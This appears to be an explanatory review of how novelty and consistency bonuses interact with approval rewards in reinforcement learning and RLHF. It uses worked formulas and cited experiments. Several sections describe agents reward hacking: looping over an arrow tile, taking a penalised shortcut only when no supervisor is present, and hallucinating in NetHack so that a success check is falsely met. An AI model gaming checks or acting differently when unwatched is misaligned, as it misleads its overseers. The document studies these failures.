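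Marklund and colleagues' general result concerns a particular kind of error, which they call conflation: a reward function that treats a state's value as if it were reward. Value here, written $V_*$, means how much more than the long-run average the agent can expect to collect from a state onwards if it follows the best policy. In the example, if the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has 97.1 and the goal 99.0. The intermediate state has a high value and a negative reward because it is only a means. A reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\kappa$ if, for some constants $c > 0$ and $k$,

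$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\kappa)\, r + \kappa V_*, \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

The constants are there because multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding the same amount to every state doesn't change the ranking of policies. With $\kappa = 0.03$, the reward for the intermediate state rises from −1 to about 1.9, while the reward for the goal stays close to 100. This $\kappa$ is large enough to produce the worst outcome, since the threshold in this example is about 0.02.

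Their theorem shows that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises $\hat r$ earns a true reward of −1 a step if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof uses the conditions $\epsilon < \kappa/3$ and $M > 9/\kappa^2$, so a $\kappa$ of 0.02 would require $M$ to exceed 22,500. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the numbers above show that trouble can start well before they are met. The theorem covers only this three-state environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can visit the most rewarding states only rarely and can linger in states that lead to them but give little reward themselves.

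The assumption of perfect approval is generous, and Marklund and colleagues worry about the approval signal itself. A rater who compares two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, although nothing good has happened yet. Raters might, for example, compare single moves from the same state and judge each by where it leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this case, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the usual way of fitting a reward model recovers the value function $V_*$ instead of the reward. In their example, this leads to the worst policy for almost any $M$ above 1. Longer clips would give a blend of reward and value.

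Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 Atari experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues in which something similar happened. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward was also high near the top of the ladder, so the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely and kept collecting reward. Finishing the level would have ended the game and the reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, whose treatment consists of resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the therapist is rewarded for each short period of resistance, and a cured patient stops coming, it gets the most reward by asking for short periods indefinitely.

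None of this work concerns novelty or consistency rewards, so applying it to them is an inference, based on the idea that information is usually a means to an end. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as how much more return an ideal agent could expect from the same physical position because of what it has learned. By that definition, exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the search, while hours of watching television static have none. A novelty reward is given for the experience itself, whatever use the agent later makes of it. If the side state in the first example is a place where the agent learns something useful, a constant bonus makes learning an end in itself, much as the bonus of 2 does for the intermediate state.

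A novelty reward need not follow $V_*$ at all, so it will rarely satisfy the definition of conflation. The three-state example, however, requires only a bonus above 1.99 in a state where the agent can remain. Many novelty rewards also fade. If a bonus on the intermediate state began at 20 and was divided by the square root of the number of visits, it would drop below 1.99 after about 100 visits. Some intrinsic rewards are only loosely connected to information. Viteri and colleagues examined one that rewards varied actions and outcomes, and in a five-state example, all the best policies under that reward observe the one informative fact only a third of the time.

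### Approval against agreement

A consistency reward competes with approval in a different way, because it does not have to accumulate over a long episode. Each reply earns it once, and the competition takes place between answers to the same question. Suppose that the approved answer scores $a$ points more with the reward model than the model's most common answer, and that the consistency reward pays $w$ to the most common answer and nothing to the others. In the full update that He and colleagues used for majority voting, the probability of each answer grows in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's removes the rescaling, which leaves

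$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{approved})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{majority})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{approved})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{majority})} \times e^{(a-w)/\beta}$$

In the earlier case, the model gives the right answer 35 per cent of the time and a wrong one 40 per cent, so the odds are 0.875. Suppose $w$ and $\beta$ are 1 and the approval lead $a$ is 0.5, meaning that 62 per cent of raters prefer the right answer. Each update multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. They fall to 0.53 after one update and 0.20 after three, and after ten the model gives the wrong answer about 170 times as often as the right one. Raters preferred the right answer in every round, but their approval only slowed the decline.

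If the approval lead is 1.5, the first update multiplies the odds by 1.65, bringing them to 1.44. The right answer is now the most common, so it also gets the consistency reward, and the next update multiplies the odds by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. The approved answer wins from any starting point if its approval lead exceeds the consistency weight. If the weight is larger, the approved answer wins only if it was already the more common answer at the start.

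The strength of the drift penalty, $\beta$, changes how fast one answer wins but not which one, as long as each round measures drift from the latest policy. With the $\beta$ of 0.005 that He and colleagues tried, a gap of 0.01 between $w$ and $a$ multiplies the odds by more than 7 in a single update. If drift were measured from the original model instead, with $\beta = 1$, the right answer would settle at about a third of the two answers' combined probability. Real training steps cover only part of a full update, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

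The formula also assumes that the model can always produce the approved answer. On hard questions it often fails, whereas agreeing with itself is easy, so the sum favours consistency even more. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that can aim for a hard main reward or settle for an easy secondary one. In one case, the careful response earns the main reward 91 per cent of the time and the easy one 10 per cent of the time. The quick response earns the main reward 10 per cent of the time and always earns the easy one. With equal weights, the careful response scores 1.01 on average and the quick one 1.10. But if people really value the main reward at 0.9 and the easy one at 0.1, the careful response is worth 0.83 to them and the quick one 0.19.

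They prove that GRPO, with its random fluctuations averaged out, ends with the quick response from any starting point whenever the rule for combining the rewards treats the two rewards alike and careful work sometimes fails. In their simulation, the policy starts out nine times as likely to choose careful work as quick work. The true reward rises before it falls, so an early check would have suggested that training was working.

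A smaller weight on the easy reward moves the problem to harder questions. Ignoring responses that satisfy both rewards, it follows from the same model that careful work has the higher expected reward only if the weight is below the success rate of careful work. A weight of 0.05 would then be too large for questions that the model gets right one time in thirty. This may help explain why, in their experiments, a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for another, although lowering the weight only delayed the collapse.

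Those experiments rewarded language models for correct answers and for other properties, including a length under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, a small Qwen model trained on the sum replied with just 1, in 8 tokens. The same model trained on correctness alone found the right answer, 4, in about 200 tokens. A larger version trained on the sum solved 22.0 per cent of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 58.1 per cent when brevity was rewarded only in correct answers. Brevity is not an intrinsic reward in the sense used here, so extending the result to consistency is again an inference. But a reward for agreement is just as easy to earn, as the model that answered 0 to unrelated questions showed.

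Lidayan and colleagues tested something close to a consistency reward, without using a language model. They trained agents to play two slot machines, with payout chances of 10 and 90 per cent, for ten pulls, and added a bonus that grew with the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. The agents stuck with that machine too often. When the worse machine happened to pay first, the best policy for the combined reward was to keep pulling it whatever it paid afterwards, and the agents never performed as well as those trained without the bonus.

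Once a model has settled on one answer, approval can do little to change it. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) includes a proof that an extra reward which has become constant drops out of GRPO's normalised advantage, leaving the main reward to determine the update. With a consistency reward, however, every reply in a group may give the same answer. If approval depends only on the answer, the approval scores are then identical too, and even a perfect approval signal gives the model no reason to change. *ICPO* (2025), which mixes a checked reward with the model's own confidence, adjusts their weights in stages to keep training stable.

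### Harmless bonuses and distracted agents

These are constructed cases, and in them a bonus changes the best policy only above a threshold. Below 0.09 a step, the side state has no effect on the best policy, and neither does a bonus of 1.98 on Marklund and colleagues' intermediate state. Designers can also make the bonus a difference between potentials, which leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the bonus's size. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this form.

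Video games give some idea of how often an ordinary bonus does harm, because the game score acts as a perfect approval signal. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2019) found that recent novelty bonuses brought no significant gain on games where points are hard to find and could lower the score on easier games. Chen, Hong and colleagues (*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, 2022) compared agents trained on 61 Atari games with and without the random-network bonus, using the single weight that worked best across games. A run with the bonus had a 49 per cent chance of beating a run without it, with a confidence interval of 46 to 52 per cent. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but did harm in James Bond, and when Chen and colleagues searched for a better weight game by game, no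 setting was reliably good. In James Bond, which counts as easy to explore, a weight large enough for the bonus to exceed the game score worked better than a small one.

Chen and colleagues also built a maze to show how a novelty bonus can fail. The goal at the top gives 1 point for every step the agent spends there, while a corridor at the bottom contains dots that move at the start of each episode, so they keep looking novel. An agent trained with the novelty bonus did worse than one trained on the goal reward alone. This failure differs from the side state because the best policy for the sum may well have been to stay at the goal. But the corridor was easier to find, and the agent could spend its training there without discovering the goal.

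Trained agents can go wrong well below the threshold. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) showed this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, using a maze whose safe path is invisible. An agent that steps off the path goes back to the start and has to remember where it went wrong. Reaching the end earns a reward of 1. They added a distracting reward of about 0.0008 for each return to a familiar square, set so that collecting it forever would be worth only about 0.16. The best policy was therefore still to reach the end, but the success rates of five kinds of network with memory fell from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent. An agent that seldom reaches the end has much more experience of the small reward than of the large one.

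In that maze, a novelty bonus brought the success rates of the two strongest networks back up to 55 and 62 per cent, about what they achieved with the bonus and no distraction. When the designers rewarded the agent directly for progress along the path, the same bonus lowered the success of four of the five networks, in one case from 75 to 61 per cent. A separate task required the agent to memorise a sequence shown at a fixed pace. There was nothing to explore, and the bonus made almost no difference.

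## How novelty leads agents to where the reward model is wrong

Real approval scores contain errors, which are larger for behaviour unlike the replies or clips the reward model learned from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, point out that ordinary training already moves the policy away from the behaviour people compared. A novelty reward trains the agent to move away sooner and further.

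### The best of 64

Suppose every familiar reply has a true value of 1, and the reward model scores these replies with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. Unfamiliar replies have a true value of 0, and their error has a standard deviation of 1.0. The errors average zero, so the reward model is unbiased. But an agent that tries many replies and keeps the highest-scoring one favors replies with large positive errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scored of 64 unfamiliar replies therefore scores about 2.3 and the best of 64 familiar ones about 1.23, so the agent chooses an unfamiliar reply with no value.

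The best of just six unfamiliar replies scores 1.27 on average, which already beats the best of 64 familiar ones. The agent normally avoids this problem because it seldom writes unfamiliar replies. If one reply in a hundred is unfamiliar, the best-scored of 64 is unfamiliar about 7 per cent of the time. If a novelty reward raises the share of unfamiliar replies to a half, that happens about 98 per cent of the time. The novelty reward can do this damage even if it doesn't count towards the final choice, because it changes which replies the reward model scores.

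Training differs from picking the best of a batch, but the exact solution for RLHF, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, leads to the same place. For a group of replies with true value $v$ and a normal error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average multiplier is

$$\exp\Big(\frac{v}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\Big)$$

| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Multiplier, familiar replies | Multiplier, unfamiliar replies |
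|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 59 | 2,981 |

With a strong penalty, training favours the replies that are really better. When the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is below about 0.5, training favours the worthless ones, because the error term grows in proportion to $1/\beta^2$ and the true value only in proportion to $1/\beta$. This happens even without a novelty reward.

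### The drift penalty and the novelty reward

The drift penalty keeps the policy near replies that the reference model would write, and a novelty reward pays it to leave them. Suppose the novelty reward for a reply is $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is larger the less likely the reference model was to write it, and suppose it has weight $w$. The best policy for the mixed reward is then

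$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 - w/\beta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes a familiar reply 100 times as often as an unfamiliar one. With no novelty reward, the familiar reply keeps that head start of 100 to 1. When $w$ is half of $\beta$, the head start falls to 10 to 1. When $w$ equals $\beta$, it disappears, and the policy's preference between the two replies depends only on the reward model's scores. If $w$ is larger still, the policy favors replies because the reference model rarely writes them. Adding a novelty reward therefore weakens the protection against overrated replies, even if $\beta$ stays the same.

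The drift penalty can also cancel the exploration bonus. Several methods build exploration into the reward model by training it both to fit the recorded comparisons and to give high scores to whatever the best policy under the penalty would write. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that with the usual KL penalty, the second requirement does not change the policies that training produces. The reward model can meet it by adding the same constant to every score, which changes neither its predictions nor the policy. Under some other forms of the penalty, the requirement pushes the policy towards replies that the reference model already writes often. The working versions of these methods rely on approximations that happen to avoid the problem.

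The paper's own bonus lowers the probability of rejected replies that the reference model writes often. Training ran for three rounds, with new comparisons in each from a separate reward model instead of human raters. A Llama model's replies beat the starting model's 73.1 per cent of the time without the bonus and between 74.3 and 75.0 per cent with it, depending on the version, which is a small gain. Performance fell when the bonus term exceeded roughly a hundredth of the size of the main training objective.

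### Paying the agent to find disagreement

Designers can estimate where a reward model is unreliable by training several and comparing their scores. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this estimate as a novelty reward, in a method called RUNE. They trained three reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The three tend to agree about behaviour that resembles the comparisons and to diverge elsewhere. The agent's reward at step $t$ is

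$$r_t = \text{mean}(r_1, r_2, r_3) + w_t\,\text{std}(r_1, r_2, r_3), \qquad w_t = 0.05\,(1-\rho)^t$$

Each score lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus never exceeds about 0.06 a step. Liang and colleagues tried values of $\rho$ from 0.00001, which halves the weight every 69,000 steps, to 0.001, which halves it every 690. At regular intervals a teacher compared pairs of clips on which the reward models disagreed, and the models then trained on the answers.

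The agents controlled a simulated robot arm in tasks such as opening doors and closing windows. The teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Across six tasks, each tested with two limits on the number of comparisons, the average success rate rose from 86 per cent without RUNE's bonus to 96 per cent with it. Liang and colleagues ran each setting five times, and on some tasks the whole gain probably came from a single run that had failed without the bonus. A more telling result is that, on the door-opening task, the reward models of agents with the bonus ended up closer to the true reward, as one would expect if the agents had been collecting behaviour that the models scored inaccurately. Bonuses for state entropy, for prediction error and for disagreement about the next state also sped up learning, though less than RUNE did.

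A count bonus for visiting a room shrinks with every visit, even if nobody has judged what the agent does there. RUNE's bonus comes from disagreement between reward models, which shrinks only when the models receive new judgements. Once the teacher stops answering, the disagreement about a given clip stays the same however often the agent repeats it, and only the falling weight $w_t$ removes the bonus. In the runs with fewer comparisons, the teacher stopped part of the way through training, and the agents still did as well as those without the bonus, or better. That is a mild test, since the bonus was small and already shrinking.

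Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, argue that RUNE sends the agent to places that have nothing to do with the task. In a task that required the robot to lock a door, their map of RUNE's visits showed no clear concentration around the lock. SENIOR instead uses the ratio

$$g(p) = \frac{f_{\text{judged}}(p)}{f_{\text{visited}}(p)}$$

where $f_{\text{judged}}$ is how common a position of the robot's hand is in the recorded preference data, and $f_{\text{visited}}$ is how common it is in the agent's recent experience. Positions that often appear in the judged clips but that the agent has neglected earn the most. The bonus therefore leads the agent back towards ground that the judgements cover, where the reward model should be more accurate. SENIOR also shows the teacher pairs of clips with clear movement in different directions, which are easier to compare.

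On six tasks, agents trained with SENIOR succeeded 97 per cent of the time on average, against 70 per cent for RUNE built on the same underlying algorithm. With another underlying algorithm, the figures were 86 and 60 per cent. Each half of the method helped when tested separately, so part of the gain comes from the better choice of clips. When Ni and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, 20 times per task, SENIOR opened a door 85 per cent of the time and RUNE 40 per cent. Performance with SENIOR's way of choosing clips fell sharply when they made a tenth of the teacher's answers wrong.

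### Turning the bonus into a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, took the same kind of measure and reversed its sign. Their method adapts the random-network bonus, but the fixed network is now part of the reward model itself. A second network learns to reproduce the internal features that this part computes for ordinary replies from the language model. Each new reply then receives the score

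$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \alpha(x,y)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\alpha$ is the second network's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In the best-of-64 example, subtracting $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the error lowers the score of the best unfamiliar reply to $2.34 - \lambda$ and that of the best familiar one to $1.23 - 0.1\lambda$. The familiar reply scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.2. With 512 replies of each kind, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 1.9, because the largest error grows with the number of replies. Adding the term instead, as RUNE does, widens the unfamiliar reply's lead.

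Yu and colleagues used the method to choose among a model's answers, without training the model on its scores. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the method chose one. They trained the second network only on the school mathematics problems, so the other two sets test how well it works on unfamiliar questions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first at the number of answers that gave the highest percentage and then at 512.

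| Problems | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

When the reward model alone chose the answer, adding more candidates eventually made the choice worse, as the example predicts. On one school problem, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first of 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th. On the two harder sets, the best rule was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical answer.

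A penalty based on a randomly initialised network worked much less well, reaching at best 74.9 per cent on school mathematics with 512 answers, against 81.0 per cent for the version that used the reward model's features. Similarly, a novelty bonus based on an ordinary random network may send an agent to unfamiliar places without singling out those where the reward model is most wrong. Yu and colleagues also proved, for linear rewards and under strong assumptions, that the advantage of cautious over plain selection grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$ for $N$ answers, which is also the rate at which the largest of $N$ normal errors grows.

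Penalizing unfamiliar replies lowers the scores of excellent ones as well as overrated ones. In the example, an unfamiliar reply that is truly worth 2 and scored correctly would fall to about 0.8 after a penalty with $\lambda = 1.2$, and would lose to a familiar reply at 1.1.

### Whether anyone judges what the agent finds

People can tell the worthless replies from the good ones. In the example, about seven of the 64 unfamiliar replies score higher than the best familiar one. If people judge those seven and the reward model learns from their judgements, the worthless replies lose their high scores and any good ones keep theirs. If the reward model is frozen, the seven stay at the top and further exploration adds more like them. The novelty reward therefore becomes dangerous once people stop judging new replies, though it is useful until then.

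Wolf and colleagues tested the second half of this claim without a novelty reward. They trained a small language model against an even smaller reward model and used a much larger model in place of human raters. When they fitted the reward model only once, the true score fell below zero after the policy had drifted far enough from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200 nats). When they collected new comparisons on the policy's latest replies and retrained the reward model, the true score stayed positive at the same distance. They got the best results by keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the policy from its original state in each round. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward model and continued from its previous round did not recover, even when they retrained the reward model. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every version.

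Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, and used the reward model's uncertainty to guide which replies the rater saw. Their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. This tenfold saving came from continual updating and guided choice together, so it cannot all be attributed to exploration. The rater was again a larger model trained on human choices. Judging continuously did not guarantee stability either. Earlier methods of continual training collapsed after some number of batches, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

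An actual bonus appears in Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It measures how poorly past comparisons cover a pair of replies:

$$b = c\,\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of numbers that describes the difference between the two replies, the $\psi_s$ are the same descriptions for past comparisons, $c$ sets the scale, and $\lambda$ is now a small constant that keeps $V$ invertible. Suppose $c$ and $\lambda$ are both 1 and $\psi$ has length 1. A kind of difference that nobody has judged earns a bonus of 1. After three comparisons of exactly that kind, the bonus falls to 0.5, and after 99 it falls to 0.1. This works like the count bonus but counts judgements instead of visits, so it shrinks only as the reward signal improves.

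After three rounds with new comparisons each time, the model's replies to general prompts beat the starting model's 92.8 per cent of the time, against 91.2 per cent without the bonus. With twice the weight on the bonus, the rate fell to 89.6 per cent, lower than with no bonus. That last comparison is hard to interpret, because a tenth of the chosen weight also did worse than no bonus (90.2 per cent), and so small a bonus would be expected to make little difference. The model that supplied the comparisons also scored the final replies.

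None of these studies gave two agents the same novelty reward and froze the reward model for only one. Support for the condition therefore comes from the worked example and from results that each test part of it.

### A wrong reward that exploration did not cure

If novelty can help an agent find better behaviour, enough exploration might lead it out of a reward hack. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao tested several ways of encouraging exploration, though not a novelty reward. They turned a set of small grid games from 2017 into text and trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play them. In some games, the agent receives a reward while a separate, hidden score records whether it did what the designers wanted.

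In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The two larger ones earned about 22 in visible reward and about 0 on the hidden score. In Absent Supervisor, the models took a shortcut across a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The largest reached about 40 in visible reward but about 25 on the hidden score.

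In Absent Supervisor, the model still settled on the shortcut when a prompt told it to consider unexplored regions, though it took longer. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference. A small bonus for varied word choice did not stop the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, because a capable model finds a strategy that gives immediate reward and never tries the others. That explanation suits Boat Race, where they estimate that completing laps would earn about 50 in visible reward, more than twice what the loop earns, so an agent that discovered laps would have reason to switch. It suits Absent Supervisor less well, because the shortcut earns more whenever the supervisor is away, and an agent that had tried every route would still take it. The designers wrote that reward by hand and did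 not revise it during training, so the agent's discoveries could not have corrected it.

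## Two mixtures that worked against their designers' intent

Çağatan and Zhao blamed too little exploration for their models staying with a flawed reward. Better exploration can also lead an agent to a flaw that a weaker agent would never have reached. This happened in NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player fights monsters, collects equipment and descends through a dungeon newly generated for each playthrough. The tutor that Wan and colleagues trained went wrong differently, because it could earn its bonus by steering the lesson without learning anything about the pupil.

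### A language model's preferences as a reward

NetHack displays a short message on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "It's solid stone." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) turned these messages into an intrinsic reward. They collected messages from games played by agents at many stages of training and formed about 500,000 pairs. Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, picked the message in each pair that suggested better play, or neither. The prompt asked the model to first write down what it knew about NetHack, and described good play as raising the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as developers do with human comparisons, and counted "neither" as an even split.

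If $r(m)$ is the reward model's rescaled score for message $m$, the agent receives

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median score, so the lower half of the scores earn nothing. A message earns an eighth of its first reward the second time it appears and a twenty-seventh the third time. Its total reward never exceeds about 1.2 times the first, however often it recurs, so the agent gains little by repeating a message, whereas a constant bonus would keep rewarding it.

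When Klissarov and colleagues removed the divisor on the task of raising the game score, the agent fell into endless loops. Llama 2 favoured picking up and using armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, but the agent's actions did not include using them, so it kept seeking something it could never do.

With the divisor in place, agents trained on the reward alone got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on the sum of the two did better still. Agents trained on Llama 2's preferences also treated the player's pet more as people do. Killing the pet earns points, and agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4 per cent of games. The agents trained on Llama 2's preferences killed it in 33.4 per cent, although that share varied widely between runs.

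### An oracle that was not there

In a harder task, the agent has to find the oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It receives a reward of 50 when it stands next to the oracle and nothing before then. Klissarov and colleagues weighted this reward by 10 and the intrinsic reward by 0.1. Agents trained on either reward alone never succeeded, but an agent trained on the weighted sum succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. (Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give 40 per cent in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such episodes.) Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on the task without demonstrations by human players, and agents trained with the random-network bonus had made none.

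Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of steps until a monster called a yellow mold appeared, then killed it and ate the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen. When the player hallucinates, NetHack draws every monster as some other, randomly chosen character. The agent, which would normally fight, then stopped attacking and tried to stay alive next to a monster. Eventually the game drew that monster as the oracle. The success check looks only at which character is displayed beside the agent, so it marked the task complete.

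After eating the mold, the agent also has to stop killing monsters while the hallucination lasts, because a dead monster cannot turn into an oracle. Agents without the intrinsic reward tend to die early, so they have practically no chance of finding the whole sequence by accident.

### Skills from one reward, a flaw in the other

The task reward outweighed the intrinsic reward. With the weights above, finding the oracle earns 500, while a message one standard deviation better than average earns 0.1 the first time it appears. It would take 5,000 such messages to match the oracle, but an episode of 5,000 steps displays only 500 to 1,000 messages, and many of them are repeats. The agent did what earned the most under the task reward as written. The fault was in how the program decided that the oracle had been found.

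That fault was there before anyone added the intrinsic reward, but it did no harm while agents were too weak to exploit it. Preferences for fighting well and staying alive gave the agent the skills to exploit it, and the check then rewarded the agent for using those skills in a way nobody had intended.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, which they define as misaligned behaviour that comes from optimising a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour when optimised alone. The definition fits the intrinsic reward better than the task reward. An agent trained only on the task reward learned nothing, so it behaved well only because it was incompetent. If it had discovered the yellow mold trick, the same check would have rewarded it for that too. On this reading, combining the rewards exposed a misalignment already present in the task reward.

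Changing either part of the mixture changed the result.

| Intrinsic reward | Check for success | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | Nothing useful |
| Original prompt | Original | To hallucinate the oracle on the first level |
| Reworded prompt | Original | To go down the dungeon and find the oracle |
| Original prompt | Passes only if the agent is not hallucinating | To find the oracle, but less often than the original check had recorded success |

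The last row shows that the agent could learn the intended solution from the same preferences once the shortcut stopped earning reward. The third row is stranger, because the new prompt meant almost the same as the old one. It asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message more likely to show improvement, and it called the texts messages instead of descriptions. These changes altered some of the model's choices and therefore the reward, which led the agent to go down the stairs. Klissarov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two prompts on the game score, so a developer who tested only on that task would have had no reason to prefer either. Rewording the prompt did not change the check, so an agent with other skills could still exploit it.

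Dharna and colleagues conclude that a more capable search may uncover exploits that earlier methods missed, so nobody should assume that an environment is free of them. The original experiments provide some support for this. Agents trained on preferences from the largest version of Llama 2 completed the oracle task much more consistently than those trained on preferences from the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with the original prompt, agents mostly completed the task by hallucinating. But when Zheng, Henaff and colleagues reran Motif with a newer Llama in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), they found no significant difference on this task between the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

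More skill can also remove an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that learned Minecraft, a building game, from videos of human players and then trained on rewards for obtaining items. By selecting an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, the agent could make the item appear without crafting it. This triggered the reward but left the agent without the tools it needed later. A version trained further on videos of only the first few minutes of play did not use this exploit. The researchers think it already knew the basic crafting steps well enough to follow them. The kind of skill the agent started with mattered, as it did with the reworded prompt in NetHack.

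Zheng and colleagues kept the oracle task in their tests and note that agents can solve it by reward hacking, so a high success rate is weak evidence that an agent can find the oracle. In their method, a language model judges the agent's latest messages during training, so the intrinsic reward adjusts to new behaviour. This would not obviously prevent the hack, because the model judges messages and the fault is in the program that awards the 50 points.

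The NetHack experiment is only partly a case of an intrinsic reward overriding human approval, because no person judged the agent's play. The intrinsic reward came from comparisons, as approval usually does, but a language model trained on human writing and human preferences made them. The signal the agent exploited was a rule in a program. The lesson applies to approval only if a reward model that overrates some kinds of reply takes the place of that rule, and an intrinsic reward teaches the agent the skills to produce those replies. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that chat models could go wrong in this way, but their experiments don't test it.

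### Paying a tutor to identify its pupil

The experiment by Wan and colleagues also used no human judgement, but the reward model that scored each lesson was a more direct substitute for it. A fixed 7-billion-parameter classifier from Google supplied the bonus after each exchange. It read the conversation so far and gave a probability to each of the two types of pupil. Pupils of the lecture type are called story pupils in the results because they mostly asked for stories.

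Wan and colleagues tried several ways of turning that probability into a reward. In the table, $p_t$ is the classifier's distribution after exchange $t$, and $u^*$ is the pupil's true type, which the designers knew because they had assigned it.

| Bonus | Formula | Uses the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $p_t(u^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ | Yes |
| Gain in accuracy | $p_t(u^*) - p_{t-1}(u^*)$ | Yes |
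| Gain in log accuracy | $\log p_t(u^*) - \log p_{t-1}(u^*)$ | Yes |
| Certainty | $\log 2 + \sum_u p_t(u)\log p_t(u)$ | No |

Suppose the pupil prefers stories and the classifier, after one exchange, gives that type a probability of 0.9. The accuracy bonus is 0.4 and the certainty bonus is 0.37. If the classifier instead gives 0.9 to hands-on activities, the accuracy bonus is −0.4, but the certainty bonus is still 0.37 because it doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right.

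Only the certainty bonus is strictly intrinsic. The other three compare the classifier's prediction with the pupil's actual preferred style, which someone has to supply. This was easy with simulated pupils, but with real ones the trainers would have to find out the style some other way.

Wan and colleagues gave every bonus a weight of 9.0 to bring the two rewards to a similar scale, so the weight does not mean that identifying the pupil counted nine times as much as teaching well.

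### Better personalisation, mixed quality

To compare the tutors, Wan and colleagues showed pairs of conversations to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, and asked it which lesson suited the pupil better and which was better overall. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each tutor won against a tutor trained on the lesson scores alone.

| Bonus | Suits the pupil | Quality |
|---|---|---|
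| Gain in accuracy | 75.25 | 40.25 |
| Gain in log accuracy | 74 | 57.5 |
| Accuracy | 63 | 40.5 |

All three bonuses made the lessons more personal. Within about 10,000 training steps, the tutor rewarded for gains in accuracy learned to ask in its first message how the pupil liked to learn. The tutor without a bonus never learned to ask, and the classifier could identify its pupils better than chance mainly because some of them volunteered their preferences.

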